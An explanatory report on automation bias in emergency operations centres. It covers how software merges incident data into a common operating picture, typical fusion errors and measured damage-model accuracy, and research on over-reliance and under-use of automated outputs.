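# Automation bias and the burden of rechecking merged data in emergency operations centres

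## What an emergency operations centre does and how software merges its data

An emergency operations centre (EOC) is where agencies gather information and coordinate resources during a disaster. Its staff work from a common operating picture, a map or display of the situation that every agency in the response uses. To assemble it by hand, they read emergency calls, field reports, sensor readings, aerial images and social media posts, work out which of them describe the same event, and plot the result. In some centres, software now does part of this work, which can save a lot of time.

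The software also sits between the staff and the evidence, which creates two opposite problems. Staff may act on the merged picture when it is wrong, or miss something because the picture does not show it; researchers call this automation bias. Alternatively, they may see one obvious mistake, stop trusting the software and go back to checking every record by hand, which takes hours they rarely have during a disaster. Researchers have studied both problems far more in military, medical and laboratory settings than in working EOCs, so it matters which setting each finding comes from.

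### Who works in the centre and what they decide

In the United States, a city, county or state usually runs its EOC through an emergency management office. The room may be nearly empty on an ordinary day. When a storm approaches, the office activates it, and people arrive from the police, the fire service, public works, public health, transport, the utilities and charities such as the Red Cross. Some centres run entirely online. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the software market for the research organisation RAND, describes emergency managers as connectors and coordinators. Hospitals, utilities, public works departments and voluntary groups do much of the response itself.

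The permanent staff is often tiny. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, cite figures from Argonne National Laboratory showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the US have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Many of the people who read the display during a disaster therefore have other jobs the rest of the year, and probably know the software from a few exercises.

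An EOC is easily confused with a dispatch centre or an incident command post. A dispatch centre answers emergency calls and sends out police, fire and ambulance crews. An incident command post stands at or near the scene, often in a vehicle or a tent, and houses the incident commander who directs the crews. Suppose a car is stuck in floodwater. The dispatcher takes the call and sends a rescue team within a minute or two, and the commander at the water's edge decides how to reach the car. The EOC deals with the whole county, which has eleven flooded roads, four boats and a hospital that may lose power by midnight. EOC staff seldom give orders to a crew. They find a fifth boat, decide which command post gets it, and try to work out what will be needed over the next twelve hours.

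Dispatch centres and EOCs therefore use different tools. A dispatch centre mostly needs help with one call at a time, and most of the dispatch examples from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), are of this kind. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant handles up to 40% of the calls on administrative lines. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software listens for keywords and alerts a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live. An error in either place affects one call, but an EOC needs software that combines many records into one picture, and an error in that picture reaches every agency that looks at it.

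EOC staff use the common operating picture to decide which zones to evacuate and which routes to use, where to open shelters, which of several competing requests gets the generators, what to tell the public, and whether the damage justifies asking the state or federal government for help. These decisions depend on one another. Officials from large cities told Greenberg and Anderson that opening shelters is often tied to the timing of an evacuation. A wrong road closure on the map can therefore disrupt evacuation and shelter plans as well as traffic. Several emergency managers also credited the common operating picture with keeping their partner agencies aligned. They call the underlying knowledge situational awareness, which covers what the hazard is doing, what it may set off next and how the response is going.

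### One report of a flooded road

Automated data fusion is software that combines records from several sources into one estimate of what is happening, where and to whom. The example below shows the steps, using an invented case and invented numbers.

At 18:42 a driver calls the emergency number to report water over Mill Road near the old bakery. A nearby stream gauge transmits a reading every fifteen minutes, and at 18:45 the reading passes flood stage. At 18:50 a highway crew sends a phone message saying that Mill Road is impassable, with coordinates attached. At 19:05 a resident posts a photograph of brown water and a half-submerged road sign, captioned "Mill Rd is gone".

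The software first has to take in all this information. The call comes as a record from the dispatch centre's own system, the gauge reading as a line of numbers, the crew's message as a form and the photograph through a social media feed. Each needs a working connection, but officials from jurisdictions of every size told Greenberg and Anderson that their existing systems often cannot exchange data, because they run on different software or follow inconsistent data standards. When systems can't exchange data, a person has to read it on one screen and type it into another. Working connections can also be lost. Twitter, now X, has restricted the free access to its data that many crisis-mapping tools relied on, and most of the products that Jensen and colleagues examined need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster may cut.

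The software then converts the data to a common time and a common system of coordinates. The gauge may stamp its readings in universal time and the dispatch system in local time. The photograph is stamped with the time it was posted, which could be an hour after the resident took it. Locations are harder to convert than times. To turn "near the old bakery" into coordinates, the software looks the phrase up in a list of local place names and then moves the point to the nearest stretch of road. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, surveyed about 150 emergency management professionals in the US and Europe during 2022 and interviewed eleven. Those in local agencies valued social media very highly for situational awareness. The study also confirmed some known obstacles to using it, including incomplete information and the difficulty of locating the events described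 in posts.

Once all the records use the same clock and map, the software looks for those that describe the same event. A simple rule might join any two flood reports within 200 metres and 30 minutes of each other. The call and the crew's message are 130 metres and eight minutes apart, so the rule joins them. The photograph has no coordinates, and the county has two Mill Roads. Depending on how cautious the software is, it either leaves the photograph unmatched for a person to look at or picks the more likely road.

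Then the software combines the matched records into an estimate. For location, a standard method weights each position by one over the square of its typical error. If the caller's position is typically off by 100 metres and the crew's phone by 20, the crew's position gets 25 times the weight, and the merged point is 5 metres from where the crew stood.

Whether the road is really flooded is a question of probability. Say that when the gauge is above flood stage, one low-lying road in ten is under water, which is odds of 1 to 9. Say also that a call like this one is eight times likelier when the road is flooded than when it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that factor:

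1/9 × 8 = 8/9, a probability of about 47%.

A crew's report is better evidence, so give it a factor of 20:

8/9 × 20 = 160/9, a probability of about 95%.

The multiplication is valid only if the two reports are independent. If the crew never saw the water and only repeated what the dispatcher had told them, the second factor should be close to 1 and the probability should have stayed near 47%. Many working systems skip this calculation and use a simpler rule, such as accepting the newest report or trusting an official source over a member of the public.

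In the last step, the software displays the result, and a stretch of Mill Road turns red on the common operating picture with the label "closed, flooding, 18:50". Somebody had to choose how probable a closure must be before the road turns red, and the line looks the same at 91% as at 99%. On some displays, a click opens the underlying records and their provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, when, and what was done to it. Without that, the officer planning bus routes can only accept the red line or disregard it.

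### The levels of data fusion

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for merging data. In the 1980s a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body, drew up a model of data fusion for military use, and others later revised it. The model sorts data fusion into levels by what the output describes.

| Level | What it does | On Mill Road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cleans up the raw signal | Removes a false spike from the gauge readings; turns the caller's speech into text |
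| 1 | Identifies and locates single things | Water covers Mill Road at this point |
| 2 | Works out how things relate | Mill Road is the only paved route to a nursing home |
| 3 | Projects what may follow | The river is still rising, so ambulances may lose the back road too by 21:00 |
| 4 | Adjusts the collection of data | Sends a drone to the back road; reads the gauge every five minutes |

Some later versions add a level 5, which covers how the system adapts to the person using it. The levels need not run in order, and a system can run several at once or leave some to people. The five steps on Mill Road stop at level 1. An officer who knows about the nursing home does level 2 without thinking about it. Software that attempts levels 2 and 3 has to take the level 1 output as given, so a flood misplaced at level 1 becomes a wrong forecast at level 3. The demand is for these upper levels. The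 participants whom Greenberg and Anderson convened saw the most promise for AI in predictive analytics, which is level 3 work.

### Three kinds of product

Vendors sell quite different products for merging data, and how far a user can check an output depends a good deal on which product generated it.

The oldest approach is rule-based feed aggregation. The software pulls in feeds, applies fixed rules such as "within 200 metres and 30 minutes", and puts the result on a map or status board. The same input always gives the same output, and a technician can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. Jensen and colleagues list products for operations centres, including Axon Fusus and Palantir's Foundry and Gotham, that combine dispatch records, video and sensor feeds in a single command view. These products now have AI features too, but their main function is still to combine feeds.

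Machine-learning products recognise patterns that nobody has written down as rules. Developers train a model on labelled examples, such as thousands of pairs of satellite images from before and after a disaster, and the model then sorts new images into classes such as "minor damage" or "destroyed". xView2 and CrowdAI work this way. The raw output is usually a score for each class, although the map may show only the highest-scoring class. A user can look at the photograph and disagree, but cannot see why the model gave that score.

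Language-model summaries are the newest of the three. Jensen and colleagues found assistants inside EOC platforms, such as Juvare AI Assistant and COBRA KAI, that summarise status board entries, draft situation reports and answer questions in ordinary language. They think AI is moving here from supplying data to supplying something closer to judgement. In practice, the user reads newly written prose. A sentence such as "access to the nursing home remains open by the back road" may be based on six records, one or none, and it reads equally well in each case.

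One platform can contain all three, and staff may not know which of them produced a given line on the screen. Jensen and colleagues also note that companies are rapidly adding AI to products that emergency managers already use, so an office can acquire a language model through an update to its old status board. The output of these tools can affect nearly every other task in the response, because situational awareness software feeds into them. In warning and evacuation, though, AI mostly supplies inputs to the decision, and people or fixed rules still issue the order and dispatch the buses.

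### How far centres had got by 2026

The fullest recent account of what emergency managers want comes from workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026. Greenberg and Anderson report on 49 participants from 37 organisations. In the opening workshops, officials identified situational awareness as their greatest challenge, whatever the size of their jurisdiction or the hazards it faced, though they represented only 14 jurisdictions. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said one county official, meaning that staff enter and combine the data manually. A rural manager described filtering "a lot of white noise" for the few items that partners needed. Participants feared that they would misread a key sign amid the noise and fail to act, or act wrongly.

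Some emergency managers already use language models for research, note-taking and summaries, sometimes through personal accounts. One state official used an internal model to cut the time needed to draft disaster declaration requests from several days to hours. These are self-reports from people who run emergency management offices, and no one observed a centre during a disaster.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies that might support emergency management. Situational awareness has the most products. The 241 built specifically for emergency management are roughly 45% of the total for that task, which implies more than 500 in all. These counts don't measure how widely the products are used. The team worked almost entirely from public information, much of it the companies' own, and did not test how any product performs.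 One product in five cannot function without another product, and 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help, which users may need during an emergency.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that most state and local emergency management offices are still at the earliest stage of AI adoption, where an organisation is aware of the technology but does not use it regularly. They infer this from a survey that Argonne published in 2025. AI was the least available of the eight technologies in that survey, while mapping software and virtual EOCs were widely available. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access to AI as those serving fewer than 50,000. Jensen and colleagues warn that access may have grown since, and it probably has, given how fast these models changed during 2026. It seems that rule-based aggregation is ordinary equipment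 in EOCs and that machine-learning and language-model products are reaching larger jurisdictions first.

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of US dispatch centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, a newer figure drawn from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Because it includes centres that were only piloting or evaluating AI, the share in regular use must be lower. Respondents wanted AI to begin with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. None of these tasks is data fusion, and the 42% should not be applied to EOCs.

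### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get them wrong

Trust is the attitude that a system will perform. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. In a merged picture, the layers differ in reliability. The gauge readings may be excellent, the damage classes fair and the locations of social media posts poor, all on one screen in the same colours. An officer who trusts the whole display equally will trust some layers too much and others too little.

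Reliance is the act of using the output, and people can rely on a system without trusting it. Two people on a night shift with 400 unread records may use the merged map despite doubting it, because they have no other way to handle the workload. People can also trust a system without relying on it. One jurisdiction in the Aspen Digital workshops has a "trust but verify" rule for a language model that assesses its plans, under which an experienced planner validates the output however good it has been. Researchers therefore need to measure trust and reliance separately. They can use a questionnaire to measure how much staff trust a system, but they need a record of what staff did to tell whether they relied on it.

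Over-reliance means using the software's output when checking the available evidence would have shown it to be wrong. On the evening of the flood, the back road to the nursing home shows no red line because no report has been matched to it. The officer assumes the road is open and sends the buses, while a message from a farmer who has seen water there sits unmatched in a queue. Emergency managers in the Aspen Digital workshops feared a similar problem with language models. They worried that their staff, especially the less experienced ones, would miss errors in the output and make decisions based on flawed results. The workshops did not record how often this happens.

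Under-use means setting the output aside when it would have served better than whatever replaces it. Suppose the map shows a flood on a road that the officer drove to work an hour ago and found dry. The officer now doubts the other forty closures too and starts phoning the highway department about each one. Some of that checking may be wise, since one wrong location can be a sign of a faulty place-name list that has caused other errors. But if the remaining closures are correct, the calls take up the evening of an officer who, in a small county, may be the only one on duty, and the map that everyone else is using gets more out of date with each call.

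## How merged data go wrong, and which errors staff can see

The officer who found that a road marked in red was dry cannot tell from the map why it was marked. A fault in merged data can corrupt one record or thousands, and many faults cause nothing that looks wrong on the screen.

### The common faults

The software can merge two events into one. The distance-and-time rule that joined the Mill Road reports will also join two house fires on the same street, and the map then shows one fire that needs one crew. Damage maps can merge buildings in the same way. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) examined two AI models that had estimated damage from satellite images after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The researchers reviewed 50 hospitals, dialysis centres and pharmacies by eye. In 13 cases, Microsoft's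 model had used one outline for several smaller buildings, which then shared one damage score. The study counted a building as damaged if the model marked more than 40% of its outline, so a collapsed pharmacy that fills a quarter of a shared outline would be counted as undamaged if the other buildings were intact.

One event can also appear on the map as two. If witnesses at either end of a long bridge report the same bus crash from 300 metres apart, the matching rule keeps their reports separate, and the centre finds ambulances for two crashes. Google's model in the Turkish study marked each building with a central point instead of an outline, and eight of the 50 facilities had several points on a single building. Damage to one wing could then count as damage to the whole hospital. No setting removes both faults, because a looser matching rule splits fewer events but wrongly joins more of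 them.

Wrong locations often start with an ambiguous name, as with the county's two Mill Roads, but others come from clerical errors. Brelsford, Tennille and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of recorded electricity outages by United States county 2014–2022*, describe EAGLE-I, a federal platform that collects power-cut figures from hundreds of utility websites every 15 minutes. They list errors such as a utility swapping latitude and longitude, which puts a Florida power cut in Antarctica, where anyone can see that it is wrong.

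Smaller shifts are harder to notice. In *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2024) compared 21,619 building outlines with drone images from nine US disasters. The outlines were 2.8 metres away from the buildings on average, far enough for software to treat a strip of garden as roof. The size and direction of the shift varied within a single image, so moving the whole layer does not correct it.

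A feed goes stale when the numbers keep arriving but stop changing. A shelter that had 60 free beds at noon may still show 60 at eight in the evening. Utilities sometimes launch a new outage map but leave the old one online, and EAGLE-I then keeps reading the old one. Its staff check weekly for utilities whose numbers haven't changed in more than four days, which is reasonable over a year but slow during a hurricane. Storage rules can also hide a stale feed. PowerOutage.us, another tracker of power cuts, saves a record only when the number of customers changes, according to *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state*. A long gap in its records could therefore mean either a steady power cut or a frozen feed.

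Missing data can make conditions look normal. If a flood washes away a river gauge, a display that draws "no reading" as zero shows a calm river. The public EAGLE-I records omit both counties with no outages and counties with no data, and users can't tell from the files which is which. Gaps are more likely when a utility's map has many outages or many visitors, because EAGLE-I's requests tend to time out then. The next reading, 15 minutes later, usually recovers the data.

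*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool for mapping building damage that avoids this fault by marking buildings under cloud as unknown. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings around Black River. A map that showed them as undamaged would have looked complete but been useless for more than half the buildings.

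A language model can also write a sentence that no record supports. The line about the nursing home's back road remaining open could be one, since situation reports often contain lines like it. In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (2025), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues list these hallucinations among the drawbacks of general-purpose models. They expect further training on emergency management data to reduce them, but give no rate. An invented sentence is slow to check because there is no faulty record to find, and the checker has to search every source before concluding that none supports it.

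### One post counted three times

The last common fault is counting one source several times. Suppose a resident posts that the Station Road bridge is out. A local radio station reads the post on air, and a volunteer group copies it onto its own map. Software that takes in all three feeds then has three matching records that look independent but all come from the resident's post.

Say that the chance of the bridge being out, before anyone reports anything, is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Say also that a report like this one is six times likelier if the bridge is out than if it is standing. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by six for the first report:

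1/9 × 6 = 6/9, a probability of 40%.

If three people had each gone to the river and looked, every report would bring its own factor of six:

1/9 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 216/9, a probability of 96%.

The radio station and the volunteers only repeated the post, as they would have done whether or not the bridge was standing, so each brings a factor of 1:

1/9 × 6 × 1 × 1 = 6/9, a probability of 40%.

Software that treats copies of a report as independent will display a 96% chance that a bridge is closed when the correct figure is 40%. If the map marks bridges red at 90%, it will show this one as closed although it is probably open, and the county may send its evacuation buses on a longer route.

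In practice, copying is seldom pure repetition. A few people who live near the bridge may decline to share a post they know is false, so a copy can carry a little evidence. If each copy multiplied the odds by 1.2, the probability would rise to 49%, still far below 96%. Software can also make the opposite mistake. If three witnesses who did look at the bridge use much the same words and the software discards two of their reports as duplicates, the probability will stay at 40% even though the bridge has collapsed.

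### What provenance can settle

Staff cannot tell from the wording alone whether the three reports are copies. They also need provenance, the recorded history of each piece of data. Barr and colleagues compare it to the chain of custody for evidence in a legal case. For the bridge, a full record would trace the radio item and the volunteers' entry back to one post by one resident.

Provenance helps with most of the other faults too. Recording when an observation was made, not just when it was last downloaded, exposes a stale feed. A status code can distinguish a true zero from a missing reading. A note on how the software found a location shows whether it used a phone's coordinates or guessed from a phrase like "near the old bakery". A sentence from a language model should come with a list of its source records. An empty list is a warning, but a model can also cite a real record that does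 not support what it wrote.

A record of where data came from does not make the original observation true. Barr and colleagues recommend C2PA, a standard that attaches a cryptographic signature to an image or document so that a later user can check its origin, but a photograph can pass that check and still show the wrong bridge. The record of origin is also easily lost. If a volunteer retypes a post, the new record shows the volunteer as the origin unless somebody notes the source.

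### Visible and silent errors

A visible error is one that staff can recognise from the display or local knowledge without a special check, such as the power cut in Antarctica. A silent error looks plausible, and staff find it only by going back to the sources. The bridge collapse shown at 96% is a silent error because a real collapse with three witnesses would look the same.

Brelsford and colleagues use almost the same term, "silent failures", for problems in EAGLE-I. Before each Atlantic hurricane season, the team looks for them by comparing the platform's figures for every utility with the utility's own map, which typically takes two months. They do this even though the platform logs its own errors every 15 minutes and government users report faults, so a fair number of errors must get past both.

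Whether an error is visible depends on who is looking. If the map lists a shelter at a school that closed two years ago, a county official who attended the school will see the mistake at once, but an officer on loan from the state will see an ordinary shelter symbol. The official's knowledge helps the centre only if the official is on duty and reports the mistake. EAGLE-I lets selected users, such as regional coordinators of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), overwrite its figures using local knowledge, which they mostly do in large events such as hurricanes and wildfires.

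A correct output can also look wrong. For example, a road floods under a blue sky because a dam upstream has released water, and an officer who sees the red line on the map takes it for a mistake. This does not meet the definition of a visible error, because the map is correct, but the officer cannot tell that from the screen and may lose trust in the map.

Robinson and colleagues found a real case of this in Toamasina, Madagascar, after Cyclone Gezani. Their tool marked many buildings as damaged in February 2026 but as undamaged in March. Some of these changes may be errors, but people had also had six weeks to repair roofs and clear debris, and the March images came from a different satellite company. Robinson and colleagues could not separate these explanations. An output that looks wrong is a reason to check the sources, but staff cannot know it is an error until somebody has checked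 them.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to see, because a flooded road that nobody plotted looks the same on the map as a dry one. A flood plotted in the wrong place is at least visible, so staff can question it.

### Error rates in real disasters

Of the layers in the common operating picture, researchers have measured error most thoroughly in aerial assessments of damage to buildings and roads. A group at Texas A&M University that includes Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy did much of the work on drone images. In August and September 2024, the group ran its damage-assessment model on images from Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes and that the researchers inspected every output by hand before emergency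 managers received it.

There is no accuracy figure for those 415 buildings. On images from four earlier disasters that were not in its training data, the model had a macro F1 of 0.554. F1 combines the share of buildings in a damage class that the model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. Macro F1 averages this score over all five classes, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing scored 0.175, so the model was much better than chance but far from reliable. Its users did not seem very interested in accuracy. When the group trained 91 disaster practitioners, only one of their questions was about how well the model performed.

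The most serious problem in the field came from the images. At Dekle Beach, Florida, the drone team had a poor connection and sent a low-resolution image, at about 25 centimetres per pixel. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82.6% of the labels changed when the researchers later ran the model on the full-resolution image. In a separate comparison at the same site, correcting misaligned building outlines changed 39.1% of the labels.

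These percentages show how often two runs of the model disagreed, not how often either was wrong, because nobody compared the labels with a ground inspection. The sample is also small, since the group corrected 46 outlines at Dekle Beach and the percentages match 38 and 18 of them. But the model changed its answer for most buildings when the image got sharper, and it cannot have been right both times. The map from the shrunken image would have had a colour on every building, like any other map. The researchers knew to distrust it because they had seen the image file.

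Road damage is harder to assess than building damage. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, labelled 657 kilometres of road in drone images from ten disasters and found that 9% of the mapped road lines lay off the actual road. They also used images held back from training to test the road model that Florida used during Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Its F1 was 0.91 for clear road, 0.26 for roads in the worst condition, such as full blockage or collapse, and below 0.01 for partial damage, so it almost never correctly identified a partly blocked road. Practitioners still found it useful in the first hours, when they had little else, and accepted more errors to get a map earlier.

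An exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026 used a newer version of the system. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the road model marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when only about 5% was. On one short stretch, it classed nearly 80% as totally damaged. They conclude that the road model is not ready for use.

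They call the building model mature because of its micro F1 of 0.834, which is weaker evidence than it seems. When every building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the share of labels that are right. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so labelling every building undamaged could have scored as much as 0.90. The exercise shows that the model classifies intact buildings in new places fairly well, but gives little evidence of how well it detects damage.

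Satellite tools have a longer record. Robinson and colleagues report results from real responses as recall, the share of damaged buildings that the software finds, and precision, the share of its damage flags that are right.

| Response | Recall | Precision | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork tornado, Mississippi, March 2023 | 80% | 86% | Field data |
| Maui wildfire, Hawaii, August 2023 | 99% | 96% | Expert reading of images |
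| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, 2025 | 96% | 82% | Expert reading of images |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, 2025 | 86% | 71% | Expert reading of images |
| Hurricane Melissa, St Elizabeth, 2025 | 76% | 91% | Expert reading of images |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, February 2026 | 97% | 79% | Expert reading of images |

In Montego Bay, 29 of every 100 buildings that the map showed as damaged looked intact to the expert. In St Elizabeth, the map missed about one in four damaged buildings. These are the developers' own figures, and most of them measure agreement with a person looking at the same kind of image. If damage is not visible from above, the software and the expert will both miss it, and their agreement score will not fall.

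An overhead view can hide damage to buildings. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels people gave the same 15,814 buildings from drone images and from satellite images after three hurricanes. At least 29% of the labels disagreed. Labels from the satellite images showed less damage, although the two sets had similar numbers of destroyed buildings. There was no ground inspection to show which set was right. The paper also reports that after Hurricane Laura in 2020, people working without AI misread drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, and repairable houses were demolished as a result.

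The software did worse in outside checks. Ramachandran and colleagues had a standard of comparison for 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, and each of the two models found three of the seven damaged ones (43%). With so few cases, the true rate could lie anywhere from 10% to 82%. Perhaps more telling, the review of 50 facilities found 11 wrong damage readings, and six of those were for completely collapsed buildings that the models missed. Robinson and colleagues give a likely reason: their method does not attribute rubble outside a building's outline to that building.

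The newest results come from *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026), which retrospectively compares counts of destroyed buildings with independent damage records. The best method, SIREN, was off by an average of 3.2 buildings per pair of before-and-after images for Hurricane Ian, 8.0 for the Eaton fire and 1.7 for the Palisades fire. It beat every other method without training on those events, by 44% for Ian but only 8% for Palisades. An error of eight buildings matters much more in a scene with ten destroyed buildings than in one with two hundred.

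### Are visible errors a fair sample?

Staff in a working centre rarely have figures like these and must rely on the mistakes they happen to notice. An officer who recognises three wrong closures among thirty may conclude that a tenth of the map is wrong, but that conclusion holds only if the visible errors are representative of all errors.

Staff do not check every kind of output equally closely. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, practitioners told Manzini and colleagues that they inspected road damage flags immediately to find out whether their vehicles could get through. They largely ignored the labels for clear roads because there were so many. Yet missed damage would be among those labels, and practitioners said it was much harder to tolerate than false alarms.

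Staff who check merged data can easily recognise a misplaced flood, but they will find it harder to recognise that one post has been counted three times. The emergency managers in the 2026 exercise usually had no direct contact with the drone teams or the person who ran the model. Manzini and colleagues warn that a decision-maker would not notice if the resulting maps were faulty.

Staff can judge the merged data on the roads they drive, but those roads may not resemble the rest of the county. The drone images were misaligned by different amounts in different places, so a good fit downtown is little evidence of a good fit on the coast. Some apparent mistakes are also not real, as the example of the road under the blue sky shows.

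Staff can badly misjudge a map's errors when they check reported closures more often than open roads. Suppose a map covers 200 stretches of road, with 20 wrongly shown as closed and 20 wrongly shown as open. Staff check most of the closures but few of the open roads, and they find 16 of the false closures and one of the false openings. Because almost all of the 17 errors they found are false closures, they conclude that the software is a bit too cautious. In fact, half of its 40 errors are roads wrongly shown as open, which could send a bus into water.

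The suspicious officer could reasonably reply that a crude mistake can reveal a deeper fault. One pair of swapped coordinates suggests a fault in the feed, which may affect every other record from it. The officer does not need a fair sample to argue this, because the reasoning is to infer the cause of one error and then identify other records that share that cause.

The 2026 exercise is a good test of the reply. Anyone could see that the road map with nearly 80% total damage was wrong, since the roads were intact. An officer who then doubted the other eight road maps would have been right, because the model had marked too much damage on all of them, mainly where the road lines did not match the images. The officer would have had no such reason to doubt the building labels, which came from a different model and used outlines that needed no manual realignment. Similarly, a stale bed count is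 a good reason to check the other figures from that shelter system, but not a reason to check the river gauges.

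## What automation bias is and how it differs from reasonable reliance

An officer who sees nothing odd on the map will usually act on it without checking, and most of the time this works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on a wrong output, such as sending buses the long way round because the map shows a flood on a dry road. An omission error means missing a problem because the software did not flag it. The officer who sent buses down the nursing home's flooded back road made an omission error by taking the lack of a red line to mean the road was open.

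The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA in the 1990s on how people behave when a computer monitors an aircraft for them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes the definition that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, which covers errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot using this heuristic, or mental shortcut, relies on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments. If the aircraft drifts off its planned altitude and no alert sounds, a pilot who is waiting for the alert will miss the drift, even though the altimeter shows it.

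If the pilot in the example had no working altimeter and followed the same silent computer, the error would be the same, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it bias, because the pilot would have no contrary evidence to ignore.

### The simulated engine fire

In an early experiment, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had crews deal with a simulated engine shutdown. They compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one, and crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist.

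Jovchevski and colleagues recount the best-known result, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of the pilots with this checklist, 75% followed the advice, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist who made the same mistake.

These percentages probably describe very few people. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe what appears to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg trip in a NASA simulator. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each item, and the other detected completed items and marked them off automatically. The paper checklist was the control. If the researchers divided the twelve crews evenly, each checklist had four crews, and 75% against 25% means three crews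 against one. Even if the checklists made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in four. The experiment illustrates a commission error well, but it is too small to show how common such errors are.

Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information whenever a procedure becomes more automatic, not only when it is electronic but also when crews perform the steps from memory. They worried that the electronic checklist encouraged crews to read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own systems. An EOC's status board encourages the same habit, because staff have little reason to phone a shelter that already has a green mark beside its name.

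### Attention under several tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and offered an explanation based on attention. Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, in which people assigned to monitor a machine stop watching it closely. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

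This could happen in an EOC during a storm, when one officer may be answering calls from partner agencies, drafting a situation report and looking for another boat while the map updates on its own. Checking the map is easier to put off than answering a call. When the officer does check it closely, it is usually right, so the check seems wasted and the officer waits longer before the next one. If the software then drops a flooded road from the map, an hour may pass before anyone notices. In a small office, there may be no colleague to catch the error either.

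Jovchevski and colleagues draw two further risk factors from the same review. The bias tends to grow when software recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and when it does not show how confident it is in each output. Most maps in EOCs only support analysis, which should reduce the bias. But many do not show how confident the software is in a closure, and a language-model assistant that proposes a bus route is recommending an action.

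Automation bias can occur even without heavy multitasking. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in medical work with only one task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. It could therefore also affect staff in an emergency operations centre on a quiet night.

### Not looking, and looking but following the software anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a person follows the software without checking available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the software anyway. In the nursing home case, an officer who never opens the farmer's message about the back road shows weak bias. An officer who opens it, finds it credible and still sends the buses because the map is clear shows strong bias. Showing the officer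 the message would probably correct weak bias but would not help with strong bias.

They regard weak bias in high-stakes work as a form of negligence. They call strong bias epistemic deference, meaning that a person treats the machine's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

One experiment, cited as an example of weak bias, had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system that sometimes gave wrong advice. On simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

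In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka used three laboratory studies to try to find out which form explains commission errors. Across the three studies, 200 students read about a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed. In one scenario, the computer recommended shutting down one aircraft engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was (for example, 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges) and then chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01 in the aircraft scenario, −0.01 in one about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear plant. In the aircraft scenario, where both sources recommended action, the students mostly followed whichever was more reliable.

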